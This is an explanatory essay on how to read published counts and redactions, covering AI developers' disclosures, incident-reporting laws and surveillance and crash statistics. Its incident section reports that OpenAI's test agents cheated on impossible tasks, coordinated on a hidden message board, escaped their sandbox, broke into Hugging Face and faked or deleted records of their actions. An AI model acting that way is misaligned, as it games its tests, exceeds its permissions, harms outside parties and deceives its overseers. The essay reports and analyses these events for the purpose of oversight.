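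The value of such an assurance depends on who gives it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a document's redactions hide a serious problem. An organisation with something to hide would nearly always deny it, so its denial might have an R of 0.9, which lowers the reader's estimate only to 18 percent. If an independent reviewer who has read the full text would spot such a problem 80 percent of the time, and would then refuse to endorse the redactions, an endorsement has an R of about 0.2 and lowers the estimate from 20 percent to 5 percent.

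Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no further redacted information from any of them was important to its conclusions. This assurance is more useful from METR than from one of the companies, though it covers only what they showed METR.

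The calculation also assumes that the reviewer can publish a refusal. If a company can block an unfavourable review, readers will see only endorsements and should treat a missing review as a warning sign. By contrast, the surveillance court's judges are independent and know exactly what the government blacked out. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can read secret opinions too, but they can't tell the public what is in them, so Senators Wyden and Schiff had to demand the release of the March opinion instead of describing it.

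### How much developers disclose

The broadest evidence on disclosure comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which gave 13 companies a score out of 100 based on whether they had made specific facts public, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

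The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in 2023, the first edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among seven mid-scoring companies that averaged 36. The researchers suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one.

The 17-point fall overstates how much companies changed. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. The new companies don't explain the whole fall, because scores also fell at companies in both editions, by 5 points at Anthropic, 14 at OpenAI and 29 at Meta. But a company could lose points on the rewritten indicators without disclosing any less. Specific omissions are clearer evidence of a retreat. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training,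 but in 2025 it did not. Readers can catch unannounced omissions like this by using the same checklist each year.

The researchers found that companies published many safety test results but often too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, and a model that has trained on a safety test may pass it without being any safer elsewhere. OpenAI has since given some of this information for Astra. It states that it built two of the alignment tests after training had finished, and that half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that had not produced any training data.

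Developers get credit on the index for disclosing information, whether or not it is true or reassuring. In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues proposed STREAM, a more detailed standard for reporting individual tests, initially those of chemical and biological capabilities. Under STREAM, developers should explain which threat a test relates to, how they built and graded it, and how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability. They should also report how the model and people performed on the test, and explain how the results led to their conclusion.

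With this information, readers could have answered many of the questions about the CB-2 judgement on Opus 5.5. But a standard for describing tests does little to reveal tests that a developer never mentions. For that, developers would have to list their planned tests before knowing the results.

### The case for redaction

The security argument for redaction is strongest for biological weapons. A full set of test questions and good answers could serve as a manual for an attacker. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test, because they would end up in the training data of later models. These are good reasons to withhold the questions, but not the number of questions, the number of attempts, the score that would have caused alarm or human experts' scores.

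Redactions about monitoring systems are harder to judge. An exact account of what a monitor misses would help anyone who wants to evade it, possibly including future models that train on the published text. But a company can publish the share of planted violations that its monitor caught without describing the ones it missed. For Astra, publishing that share for each model would help readers decide whether the 53 percent drop in flags reflects better behaviour or weaker detection. The company could give a reviewer the details of the missed violations immediately and publish them after fixing the weaknesses.

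Companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping rivals from copying their methods. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business. This is only a partial answer, because IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value openness more than consumers do, and it has less to lose than Anthropic or OpenAI from revealing how it trains its models.

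Trade secrets are hardest to ignore when the safety argument depends on them. One of the four lines of evidence in Anthropic's August report is that the company's training methods probably did not produce hidden misalignment. Readers can't judge that without knowing those methods, and a full description would be very valuable to Anthropic's competitors. A reviewer bound to secrecy can read it instead. METR published its review of that part of the report on 20 October, about two months after the report appeared and four weeks after Anthropic had cited the review's conclusion in the system card for Opus 5.5.

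## What does a count of AI incidents count?

System cards describe how models behave in tests. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's tests turned into a break-in at another company. Published figures for that single event range from one to more than 70,000.

### One break-in, many totals

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran copies of them as *agents*, each working on a task by itself, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a place in OpenAI's systems where they could leave each other messages. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how the test would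 be scored.

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR. Hugging Face had already reconstructed the attack from its side, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Between them they offer at least eight ways to count what happened:

| Unit | Total | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 | OpenAI |
| Outside parties affected | 1 to 3 | OpenAI |
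| Models involved | 2 | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face server workers on which agents ran code | 41 | OpenAI |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 | METR |
| Agents on the message board | about 1,200 | METR |
| Recorded events in the attack | more than 17,000 | Hugging Face |
| Messages and files on the board | over 70,000 | METR |

Even the number of victims is open to argument. Hugging Face is the obvious one, but the agents also broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and used somebody's account at a company OpenAI calls "Organization 1" to store credentials and other material. OpenAI found no sign of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of that account, so the company would belong in a count of unauthorised access but not in a strict count of victims.

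The figure of 700 is the easiest to misread, because it refers to 700 runs of two models, not a group of 700 different hackers. If OpenAI had launched half as many runs, perhaps only 350 would have joined, but the models would have been no better behaved.

METR also gives a rough denominator. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so even if there were only 20,000, at most 3.5 percent joined the attack. Agents mostly joined after finding the message board and reading what others had written there, much as 700 cases of food poisoning can come from one kitchen. The percentage therefore doesn't measure each agent's chance of attacking somebody. The number who joined might have been close to zero without the board, or several thousand with a busier one.

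The "1" at the top of the table is a choice as well. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood Research employee on METR's team, describes the attack as an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat, so the incident could be the attack by 700 agents or the cheating by 1,200. OpenAI's chronology could also fill several entries in a list of incidents:

- On 13 May an agent used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file.
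- On 26 May agents used six more such credentials to create a repository on the site.
- From 26 June to 5 July agents controlled an internal OpenAI service.
- From 8 to 13 July agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.
- On 19 July agents running a different model regained control of the internal service.

OpenAI says it has no evidence that the 26 May episode was connected to the July break-in. That is a reason to count it separately, but OpenAI includes it in the "relevant activity" around one incident.

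METR's totals cover only part of this history. Its investigation focused on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI had excluded the events of May and 19 July. METR says that agents also used other, smaller message boards and that its data are missing a small fraction of the activity. The 1,200 is therefore the number of agents on the main board in one week, and the number that communicated without permission in 2026 is higher.

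### What the law counts

In SB 53, the California Legislature defined a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage)
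- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

California sets a high threshold for counting an incident. The theft of the weights of the most capable model in the world would not count if the thief hurt nobody with the model.

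*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. The EU's AI Act has its own term, "serious incident", and a different list of harms.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
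| Threshold | The four categories above | The same four | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" for the most capable general-purpose models |
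| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, whichever authority suits the incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that defines "undue delay" in days. It gives developers two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm.

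Suppose a chatbot's medical advice leaves one user seriously ill. That could be a serious incident in the EU, where indirect harm can count. It would not be a critical safety incident in California, because one illness is far below the catastrophic threshold and nobody lost control of the model. Now suppose a model deceives its developer in a way that points to a future catastrophe, and the developer catches it before anyone is harmed. That would count in California but not in the EU, whose definition requires harm to have occurred. One total therefore can't substitute for the other, and their sum would have no clear meaning.

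A narrow definition has some advantages. In the week of the Hugging Face attack, agents sent tens of thousands of unauthorised messages. A law that required a report on every unauthorised act would overwhelm the handful of state employees who read the reports. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Broad reporting duties can also penalise the companies that search hardest for problems, as Amazon found when it searched its training data.

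Arnold and Llerena reply that California requires very little in each report, so it can reasonably require more reports. They would keep narrow definitions for duties that take a company a lot of work and use a broad one for a short notice. They also object that, before the duty to report applies, SB 53 requires a developer to decide whether a model deceived it or showed increased catastrophic risk, which is often what an investigation has to find out. This objection seems right. It means that if two developers had identical incidents, one could report an incident and the other none, depending on how each judged a question that neither had finished investigating.

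### Would the 2026 break-ins count?

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm of a kind that nobody has alleged, so whether the hack was reportable depends on the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer.

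The exclusion in California's AI law covers only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the exclusion arguably didn't apply. They were less sure that the case involved deception, because when they wrote in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

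METR's report largely answered that question. The agents extensively researched how to fake, edit and delete the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful faking, all small-scale. OpenAI could still argue that the agents wanted to fool an automated marking system, which isn't the same as "monitoring". But the argument that the agents were deceptive is much stronger than it was in July.

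The remaining requirement is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered it the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with limited damage falls far short of 50 deaths. OpenAI's report makes it a little easier to satisfy. The company calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation and describes the abilities they showed as "a critical shift in the security landscape". SB 53 also lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of the routes to catastrophe.

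The Office gave its answer 16 days before METR and OpenAI published this evidence. It may have known more than the public did, and it may have been right. But the "no" is best treated as an early decision on a close question. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, so this case too can count as one disclosure, three victims or 15 systems. Meta disclosed a similar case over the summer, and in September Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked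 a German website in May.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports, citing Politico, that the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosures did not trigger California's law. Mission Local says the same of the German case. The table compares these reports with what the wording of the laws suggests.

| Break-in | California, as reported | California, on the wording | EU, on the wording |
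|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | No | Probably not | Doubtful |
| OpenAI's agents and the German website | No | Doubtful, with few facts public | Doubtful |

Anthropic's case is weaker than OpenAI's under California law unless Anthropic's models also deceived the company. The answers would be the same under New York's law, which has the same definition but wasn't yet in force.

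Every entry in the EU column is doubtful for two reasons. First, a break-in fits the Act's definition only if it seriously harms property, infrastructure or people, although the code of practice mentions cyberattacks by name. Second, the Act's duties apply to models that a company has put on the EU market, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

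So an official California count of critical safety incidents for the summer of 2026 could be zero, even though three of the largest developers disclosed during those months that their models had got into other organisations' systems. In August, OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). If California widens the definition, the total will probably rise the following year, and readers will need to remember that the definition changed.

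### California's annual report

An incident reaches a published total only if a developer discovers it, decides that it qualifies and reports it in time to the Office of Emergency Services, which runs an online portal for these reports.

An incident report can be very short. The state's form must cover the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Office must review every report from a developer, but it can choose whether to review those that members of the public submit through the portal.

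The rest of the section, as reprinted by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from public-records requests, so outsiders will depend on the Office's yearly report. That report must give "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents reviewed since the previous report, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

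The count therefore includes only incidents that the Office has reviewed. If a developer reports an incident in late December and the Office finishes its review in February, the incident is counted in the following year's report. A tip from a member of the public that the Office never reviews is not counted in any report.

The report could still be useful. The form has fields for why each incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, so the Office could publish the number of incidents in each of the four categories and the number that happened inside companies before release. A single entry for a model that deceived its developer would be important news, even without the developer's name. If the Office asks for both dates, it could also publish the number of days between each incident and its discovery.

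The published count is unlikely to show which company had the incidents, or whether three incidents happened at one company or three. Very few companies train models large enough for the law to apply, so almost any detail might identify one of them. An official who interprets "anonymized" strictly may therefore publish little more than a total.

How much a zero would reassure a reader depends on what the reader fears, as with the FISA letters. Suppose the reader fears that AI agents under test often break into other companies. If the Office keeps to its reading of August 2026, the total includes such break-ins only when they hurt someone. A zero is then about equally likely whether break-ins are common or never happen, so R in the detection test is close to 1. A zero would be more reassuring to a reader who fears that a runaway model has already injured people, because a developer that concealed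 such a case would be breaking the law. It would be more reassuring still if readers could be sure that developers comply, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The state will receive relevant information that the yearly count leaves out. Large developers must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Cal OES's portal page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, invites them to submit these summaries confidentially. A developer might well discuss a break-in in one of them. But the law requires the annual report to cover only critical safety incidents, and the summaries are also exempt from records requests.

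The total could also fall for a reason unrelated to safety. SB 53 lets the Office accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if that rule doesn't require anyone to notify California. If the federal government adopted such a rule and the Office accepted it, developers could send their reports to the federal government instead, and California's total might drop to zero.

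No first edition or draft appears to be public yet. The state's list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) gives the due date as 1 January 2027 and showed no filing in August. The law requires the Office to send the report to the Legislature and the Governor and doesn't mention publication, but the list has a column for a link, so the public will probably be able to read it. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still treated the sorting of incident information as one of the choices California had to make.

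### Counts from a fixed number of test runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a different kind of count in August 2026. It reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Readers can therefore see both the number of actions and the share of runs in which they occurred.

Counting runs and counting actions measure different things. In total, 8 percent of runs had at least one unsanctioned action, which shows how often something went wrong. The affected runs averaged 1.9 such actions, which gives an idea of how far things went once they had started. That average can hide large differences between runs, since one run could have had ten of the actions and the other nine affected runs one each.

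A denominator also lets a reader estimate how much chance might have affected the result. If the runs were independent, 10 out of 122 is compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 14 percent. If a newer model's true rate were still 8 percent, the chance of 122 clean runs would be about 3 in 100,000, so a later result of zero would let a reader conclude with some confidence that the newer model behaved better on those tests. A zero in California's report would not support that conclusion, because nobody knows how many opportunities for an incident there were.

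The drawback is that the 8 percent rate applies only to the tests. The institute chose the tasks, and a company's own employees may give a model more access or tasks more likely to lead to an incident, or may supervise it more closely. Multiplying 8 percent by the number of times people use a model therefore wouldn't give the number of real incidents.

Developers have the records to calculate a rate that is closer to real use. OpenAI says that since July it has reviewed millions of past training and testing runs to study misaligned behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training data to learn how often similar incidents occurred. The public would learn more about the risk of another incident like the one at Hugging Face from a result such as "40 unauthorised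 attempts to reach the internet per million training runs" (an invented figure) than from the number of known break-ins.

### Databases built from the news

Anyone who wants a running total of AI incidents today has to use a public database. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems, most of them press articles, and groups articles about the same event under one number. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news coverage. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used the AI Incident Database to report 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023.

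Grouping the articles solves one problem. Thousands of stories about Hugging Face need not become thousands of incidents. But an event that no journalist writes about doesn't become an incident at all, so the total depends on two things:

incidents listed = incidents that happened × share that reached the press

If 1,000 incidents happen every year and the share that the press reports rises from 10 to 16 percent, the database gains 160 new entries a year instead of 100. That is a 60 percent increase, even though the number of incidents hasn't changed. Incidents may have increased in 2024, since far more people were using AI, but far more journalists were also writing about it.

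The German website is an example of this effect. Agents hijacked it in May, when few reporters were looking for such incidents. Many were looking after the Hugging Face incident in July, and Reuters found the hijacking. A database built from news reports would have gained an entry in September because of the July incident.

The press also covers some kinds of harm more than others. It is more likely to report a hack with a named victim than a hundred people each getting slightly wrong advice about their medicines, which they may never discover was wrong. Incidents inside a company reach the press only if the company, a victim or an employee talks. In July KQED listed Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers as companies that hadn't disclosed any escapes by their models. It warned that escapes might still have happened, and within days Meta disclosed one.

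These databases are still good for finding examples. Someone who wants to know whether an AI agent has ever broken into another company can look it up and read the original articles, which they can't do with an aggregate report.

### The delay before disclosure

A count also doesn't show how long an incident stayed secret. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer. On 20 July it found evidence that its own agents were involved, and it announced this on 21 July. For five days, the public knew about an attack by an AI agent that no developer could have included in its incident count.

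OpenAI made its announcement ten days after the attack began, which is fairly quick. It took much longer to disclose the earlier episodes. Agents first reached the internet through the internal service by 26 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time, but OpenAI did not describe these events publicly until August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

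A deadline that runs from "discovery" leaves room for argument about when a company discovered something. Suppose California's definition had covered agents that escape from a test. The 15 days could have started on any of four dates in OpenAI's chronology:

| What OpenAI knew | Date | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet | about 26 May | 10 June |
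| Staff traced an alert to agents in a hacking test and let the test continue | 27 June | 12 July |
| Staff found that agents had taken over an internal service | 5 July | 20 July |
| Staff found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August |

Using the earliest date, the state would have received a report a month before the attack, rather than two weeks after it was widely reported, as it would using the latest. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand in early July why the message board mattered, so it could argue in good faith for the latest date. The incident would look the same in a yearly total whichever of the four dates was used.

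Delays in disclosure also distort trends. Judging by disclosure dates, AI break-ins seemed to begin suddenly in July 2026, but they had been going on since at least April, when the first of Anthropic's cases took place. Delays also tend to make the most recent months look better than they were. If ten incidents happen every month and each becomes public exactly three months later, a list compiled on 31 December will show ten for September and none for October, November or December.

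A count can correct for this if it gives both the date each incident happened and the date it became known. Readers could then see the usual delay and treat the latest months as incomplete. California's form must ask for the date of the incident, and the Office will know when each report arrived, so it could publish the typical delay without naming anyone.

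## When have published figures let outsiders find a problem?

Most totals in surveillance reports and AI developers' reports would have looked much the same whether or not anything was wrong. But outsiders have sometimes used published figures to find problems. For example, they have shown that the U.S. courts' count of wiretaps was unreliable, and have identified fatal car crashes whose details the manufacturer had blacked out.

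### Wiretaps

Under a 1968 law, judges and prosecutors must report wiretap orders in criminal cases to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which publishes the totals in a yearly Wiretap Report. These wiretaps are separate from intelligence surveillance under FISA. The Office reported 3,554 wiretaps for 2014. T-Mobile published its first transparency report the same day that report came out, so all four of the largest phone companies had given figures for that year. In *Wiretap Numbers Don't Add Up*, published by Just Security in 2015, Albert Gidari, a lawyer who worked on privacy at Stanford, added up the four companies' figures and got 10,712, three times the official number.

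An earlier warning came from Techdirt's *Gov't Says They Requested 24,270 Wiretaps In Total* (2012), which pointed out that Sprint alone reported 52,029 wiretap orders over five years. The official figures for all companies together were less than half that, even with intelligence orders included.

Such a gap could mean that courts and prosecutors were failing to report most wiretaps, or only that the two sides counted differently. A week after his first post, Gidari tested several explanations in Just Security's *The Government’s Wiretap Orders Still Don’t Add Up*. Extensions of 30-day wiretaps could explain only part of the gap, even if phone companies counted each one as a new order. Judges granted 1,532 extensions in 2014, and adding them to the 3,514 wiretaps that investigators installed gives 5,046, less than half of the companies' total. Differences in timing matter little, because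 wiretaps that run into January roughly replace those that ran over from the year before. Sending one order to several companies would not explain much either, since 96 percent of the wiretaps were on mobile devices and only one company serves each phone.

Some orders cover several phones, which a company might count separately. Gidari accepted that this could explain part of the gap, but he read a table in the Wiretap Report as showing only 3,552 targeted devices or locations. That reading is doubtful. The figure is almost identical to the number of orders, probably because the table lists each order once, however many phones it covers. If the average order covered two phones, and the companies counted every phone and every extension, the official figures would imply about 10,000 wiretaps, close to what the companies reported. An outsider can't tell whether this happened without knowing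 the average number of phones per order.

Gidari also found that prosecutors had sent no report on 1,081 of the 3,554 wiretaps, almost a third. The Office knew about these from the judges, so they don't explain the gap. But if so many prosecutors ignored the law, some judges probably did too, and the total would omit any wiretap that neither the judge nor the prosecutor reported.

Gidari (2016), in *Wiretap Numbers Still Don't Add Up*, repeated the comparison for 2015 with much the same result. Anyone can now repeat it for 2025:

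| | 2014 | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps in the courts' report | 3,554 | 4,148 | 1,735 |
| Wiretap orders reported by the largest phone companies | 10,712 | 11,633 | at least 3,904 |
| Companies' orders per wiretap in the courts' report | 3.0 | 2.8 | at least 2.2 |

T-Mobile's *Transparency Report for 2025* (2026) lists 2,755 wiretap orders, over 1,000 more than the official count for the whole country in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Verizon's *United States Transparency Report* lists 605 for the year, and AT&T's *Transparency Report* lists 544 for the second half alone. T-Mobile, which has absorbed Sprint, is roughly the same size as Verizon but reports more than four times as many orders. This suggests that the companies count orders differently, which would explain part of the gap between their figures and the courts'.

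The mismatch eventually led to an official inquiry. Senator Wyden wrote to the courts' policy-making body in 2017 to ask for a better method, and from 2019 to 2021 the courts' research centre questioned judges, prosecutors and outside experts, including Gidari. According to The Markup's *Federal Study Acknowledges Failures in Police Surveillance Oversight* (2021), participants agreed that the Wiretap Report was consistently inaccurate. Some participants weren't sure whether adding a phone to an investigation required a new wiretap order or only an extension. Some states refused to report, and the Office had no power to make them. The study was the first time the federal courts had publicly acknowledged the failure. But nobody seems to have established how much of the gap comes from missing reports and how much from different units.

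The Office now states that it leaves out reports that fail its quality checks, but not how many. Some of its figures are still puzzling. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2024* explains in a footnote that the average cost of a wiretap fell 95 percent because wiretaps in Suffolk, New York, had a reported cost of $4.5 billion the year before. The Drug Enforcement Administration had 1,157 wiretaps in 2024 and Homeland Security's investigators had 133. Together these equal the 1,290 wiretaps that federal judges authorised, which would leave none for the FBI. Either the agencies' figures cover different wiretaps from the total, or other agencies' wiretaps are missing.

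### Forty targets and half a billion records

The USA FREEDOM Act ended the bulk collection of phone records that a leak had exposed in 2013. Under the programme that replaced it, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order based on a particular phone number or device. It could then collect the target's records and those of people in contact with the target. ODNI published both the number of targets and the number of records:

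| | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 40 | 40 |
| Targets | 42 | 40 |
| Call records | 151 million | 534 million |
| Records per target | 3.6 million | 13.4 million |

The number of records more than tripled while the number of orders stayed the same. Privacy advocates noticed at once, and a commentary in Just Security argued that the new law might not have brought the reforms its sponsors expected. In June 2018, the NSA announced that it had found "technical irregularities" in the records phone companies were sending and that it was deleting three years' worth. By March 2019, the press had reported that the programme had been idle since at least September 2018, and in April the Wall Street Journal reported that the NSA had recommended dropping it.

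All of this was public before Landau and Lubin (2020) tried to explain the numbers in *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value*. Their account, which they call "necessarily speculative", draws on how phone networks handle and record calls to show how a few dozen orders can lawfully yield an enormous number of records. As an invented example, suppose a target's phone was in touch with 900 other numbers in a year, each of these made or received 20 calls and texts a day, and two phone companies each supplied a record of every call and text. That would produce 900 × 20 × 365 × 2, or about 13 million records.

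Landau and Lubin also offer what they describe as the first explanation of the irregularities that fits the facts. The law had moved much of the work from the NSA to the phone companies, which had to build systems that could answer repeated queries spanning several companies. The companies also had to supply call records from data they no longer stored in that form. Landau and Lubin stress that such a system is hard to build correctly.

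They conclude that the debate should move from whether the NSA collected too much to whether the programme was useful. Terrorists had switched from phone calls to internet messaging, and most recent attackers in the United States had acted without instructions from abroad. The NSA had already scaled back its claims about the earlier bulk programme under questioning. In June 2013 its director cited 54 cases in which the agency's bulk collection had contributed to its understanding of terrorist activity. By December he credited the phone records with a role in eight. The following year the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the phone records had helped identify only one previously unknown terrorist suspect in the United States.

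The published figures only partly revealed the problem. A reader who saw 534 million records in spring 2018 had good reason to ask for an explanation, but could not tell whether the phone companies had sent records that the NSA wasn't entitled to. Heavily used phones could have produced a similar total, so R in the detection test was not far above 1 for this problem. The public learned of the irregularities from the NSA. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later found no evidence that the agency had received prohibited information such as names or locations. A count of records could not have shown whether it had.

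### The audit of national security letters

Outsiders had even less information about the FBI's national security letters, because the totals for the early 2000s were classified. When Congress renewed the Patriot Act, it directed the Justice Department's Inspector General to examine how the FBI had used the letters from 2003 to 2005.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of National Security Letters* (2007) drew on interviews with over 100 officials. The Inspector General told Congress that auditors also read a sample of case files in four field divisions, including Chicago and New York. They compared the letters in these files with the database the FBI used for its reports to Congress, and found letters that were missing from the database. Officials who had read the review told journalists that the FBI had understated the number by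 about 20 percent. The FBI had recorded more than 143,000 requests over three years, so an error of that size would mean roughly 30,000 missing requests.

The files also showed that the FBI had missed most of its own violations. According to the press report *Frequent Errors In FBI's Secret Records Requests*, the auditors found 22 possible violations in a sample of 293 letters, or 7.5 percent. The FBI had identified 26 in all its other cases, so a reader of its figures would have thought violations extremely rare. Officials said the errors did not appear to be deliberate.

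No outsider could have done this, however good the published totals were, because the case files were secret. The auditors succeeded because agents kept the letters in those files for their investigations, whether or not anyone later entered them in the database. But files can have gaps too. The Inspector General later found that the FBI had also obtained phone records through informal emergency requests, known as exigent letters, without tracking the requests or keeping copies of them.

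The audit led to changes, which the Inspector General checked in a follow-up review a year later. His staff examined a new system for tracking the letters and went back to case files to see whether the FBI's own review of them was accurate. Some passages of the original report stayed secret until February 2016, when the Inspector General re-released it with fewer redactions after the New York Times had sued for access.

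### Crashes of automated cars

Car-safety regulators publish records much closer to the case files. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars or driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise, such as Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA publishes an entry for each crash, with a written description of what happened and details such as injuries and what the car hit.

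Such entries can reveal reporting delays. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after noticing numerous reports of crashes from several months or more earlier. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) notes that most of these reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. The regulator could spot this by comparing the date of each crash with the date of its report. A yearly total would not have shown that the reports were late.

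The entries also led NHTSA to investigate the technology itself. According to a copy of a Verge article (2024), most of the agency's investigations into Tesla's driver assistance centred on crashes reported under the order. Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported up to October 2024. But Tesla had sold more cars with such systems and collected more data from them, so the count doesn't show that its system was more dangerous than its rivals'. A fair comparison would require the number of miles each company's cars drove with the system switched on.

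Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold parts of an entry as confidential business information. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* lists three such fields under the June 2025 version of the order: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written description. NHTSA told Business Insider that the law restricts its release of information that companies label confidential.

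Tesla at first redacted the description in every report of a crash involving its self-driving cars. Torque News compared Tesla's 18 reports with 697 from Waymo, the robotaxi company, which had described every incident. A reader could still tell from Tesla's remaining fields that two of the 18 crashes had injured someone and that five had involved a fixed object. But one crash involved a cyclist, and the entry would have looked the same whether the car had hit the cyclist or the cyclist had ridden into a stationary car. R was therefore close to 1 for a reader who wanted to know whether the software was at fault.

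In 2026 Tesla released the redacted crash descriptions. Electrek counted 17 crashes and found that the automated system wasn't to blame for most of them, though a few were worrying. The redactions had mostly hidden evidence in Tesla's favour. As with Amazon's reports of child abuse material, a little more detail would have spared Tesla some suspicion.

Tesla also blacks out most of its federal reports on driver assistance, but journalists have found a way around the redactions. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* matches the reports one by one with fatal crashes that local news had covered as ordinary accidents. The news stories can supply the circumstances that Tesla withheld, and the federal reports show that driver assistance was involved. This method works best for deaths, which the press usually covers, and would do little for minor crashes,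 such as a car damaging a fence at night.

In 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports on some less serious crashes involving driver assistance. An industry analyst told The Verge that this would affect Tesla far more than other companies. A later fall in Tesla's total therefore wouldn't show that its cars had become safer. But a researcher with records of individual crashes can remove the exempted kind from the older data and compare the rest with the newer data.

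### How most surveillance problems came to light

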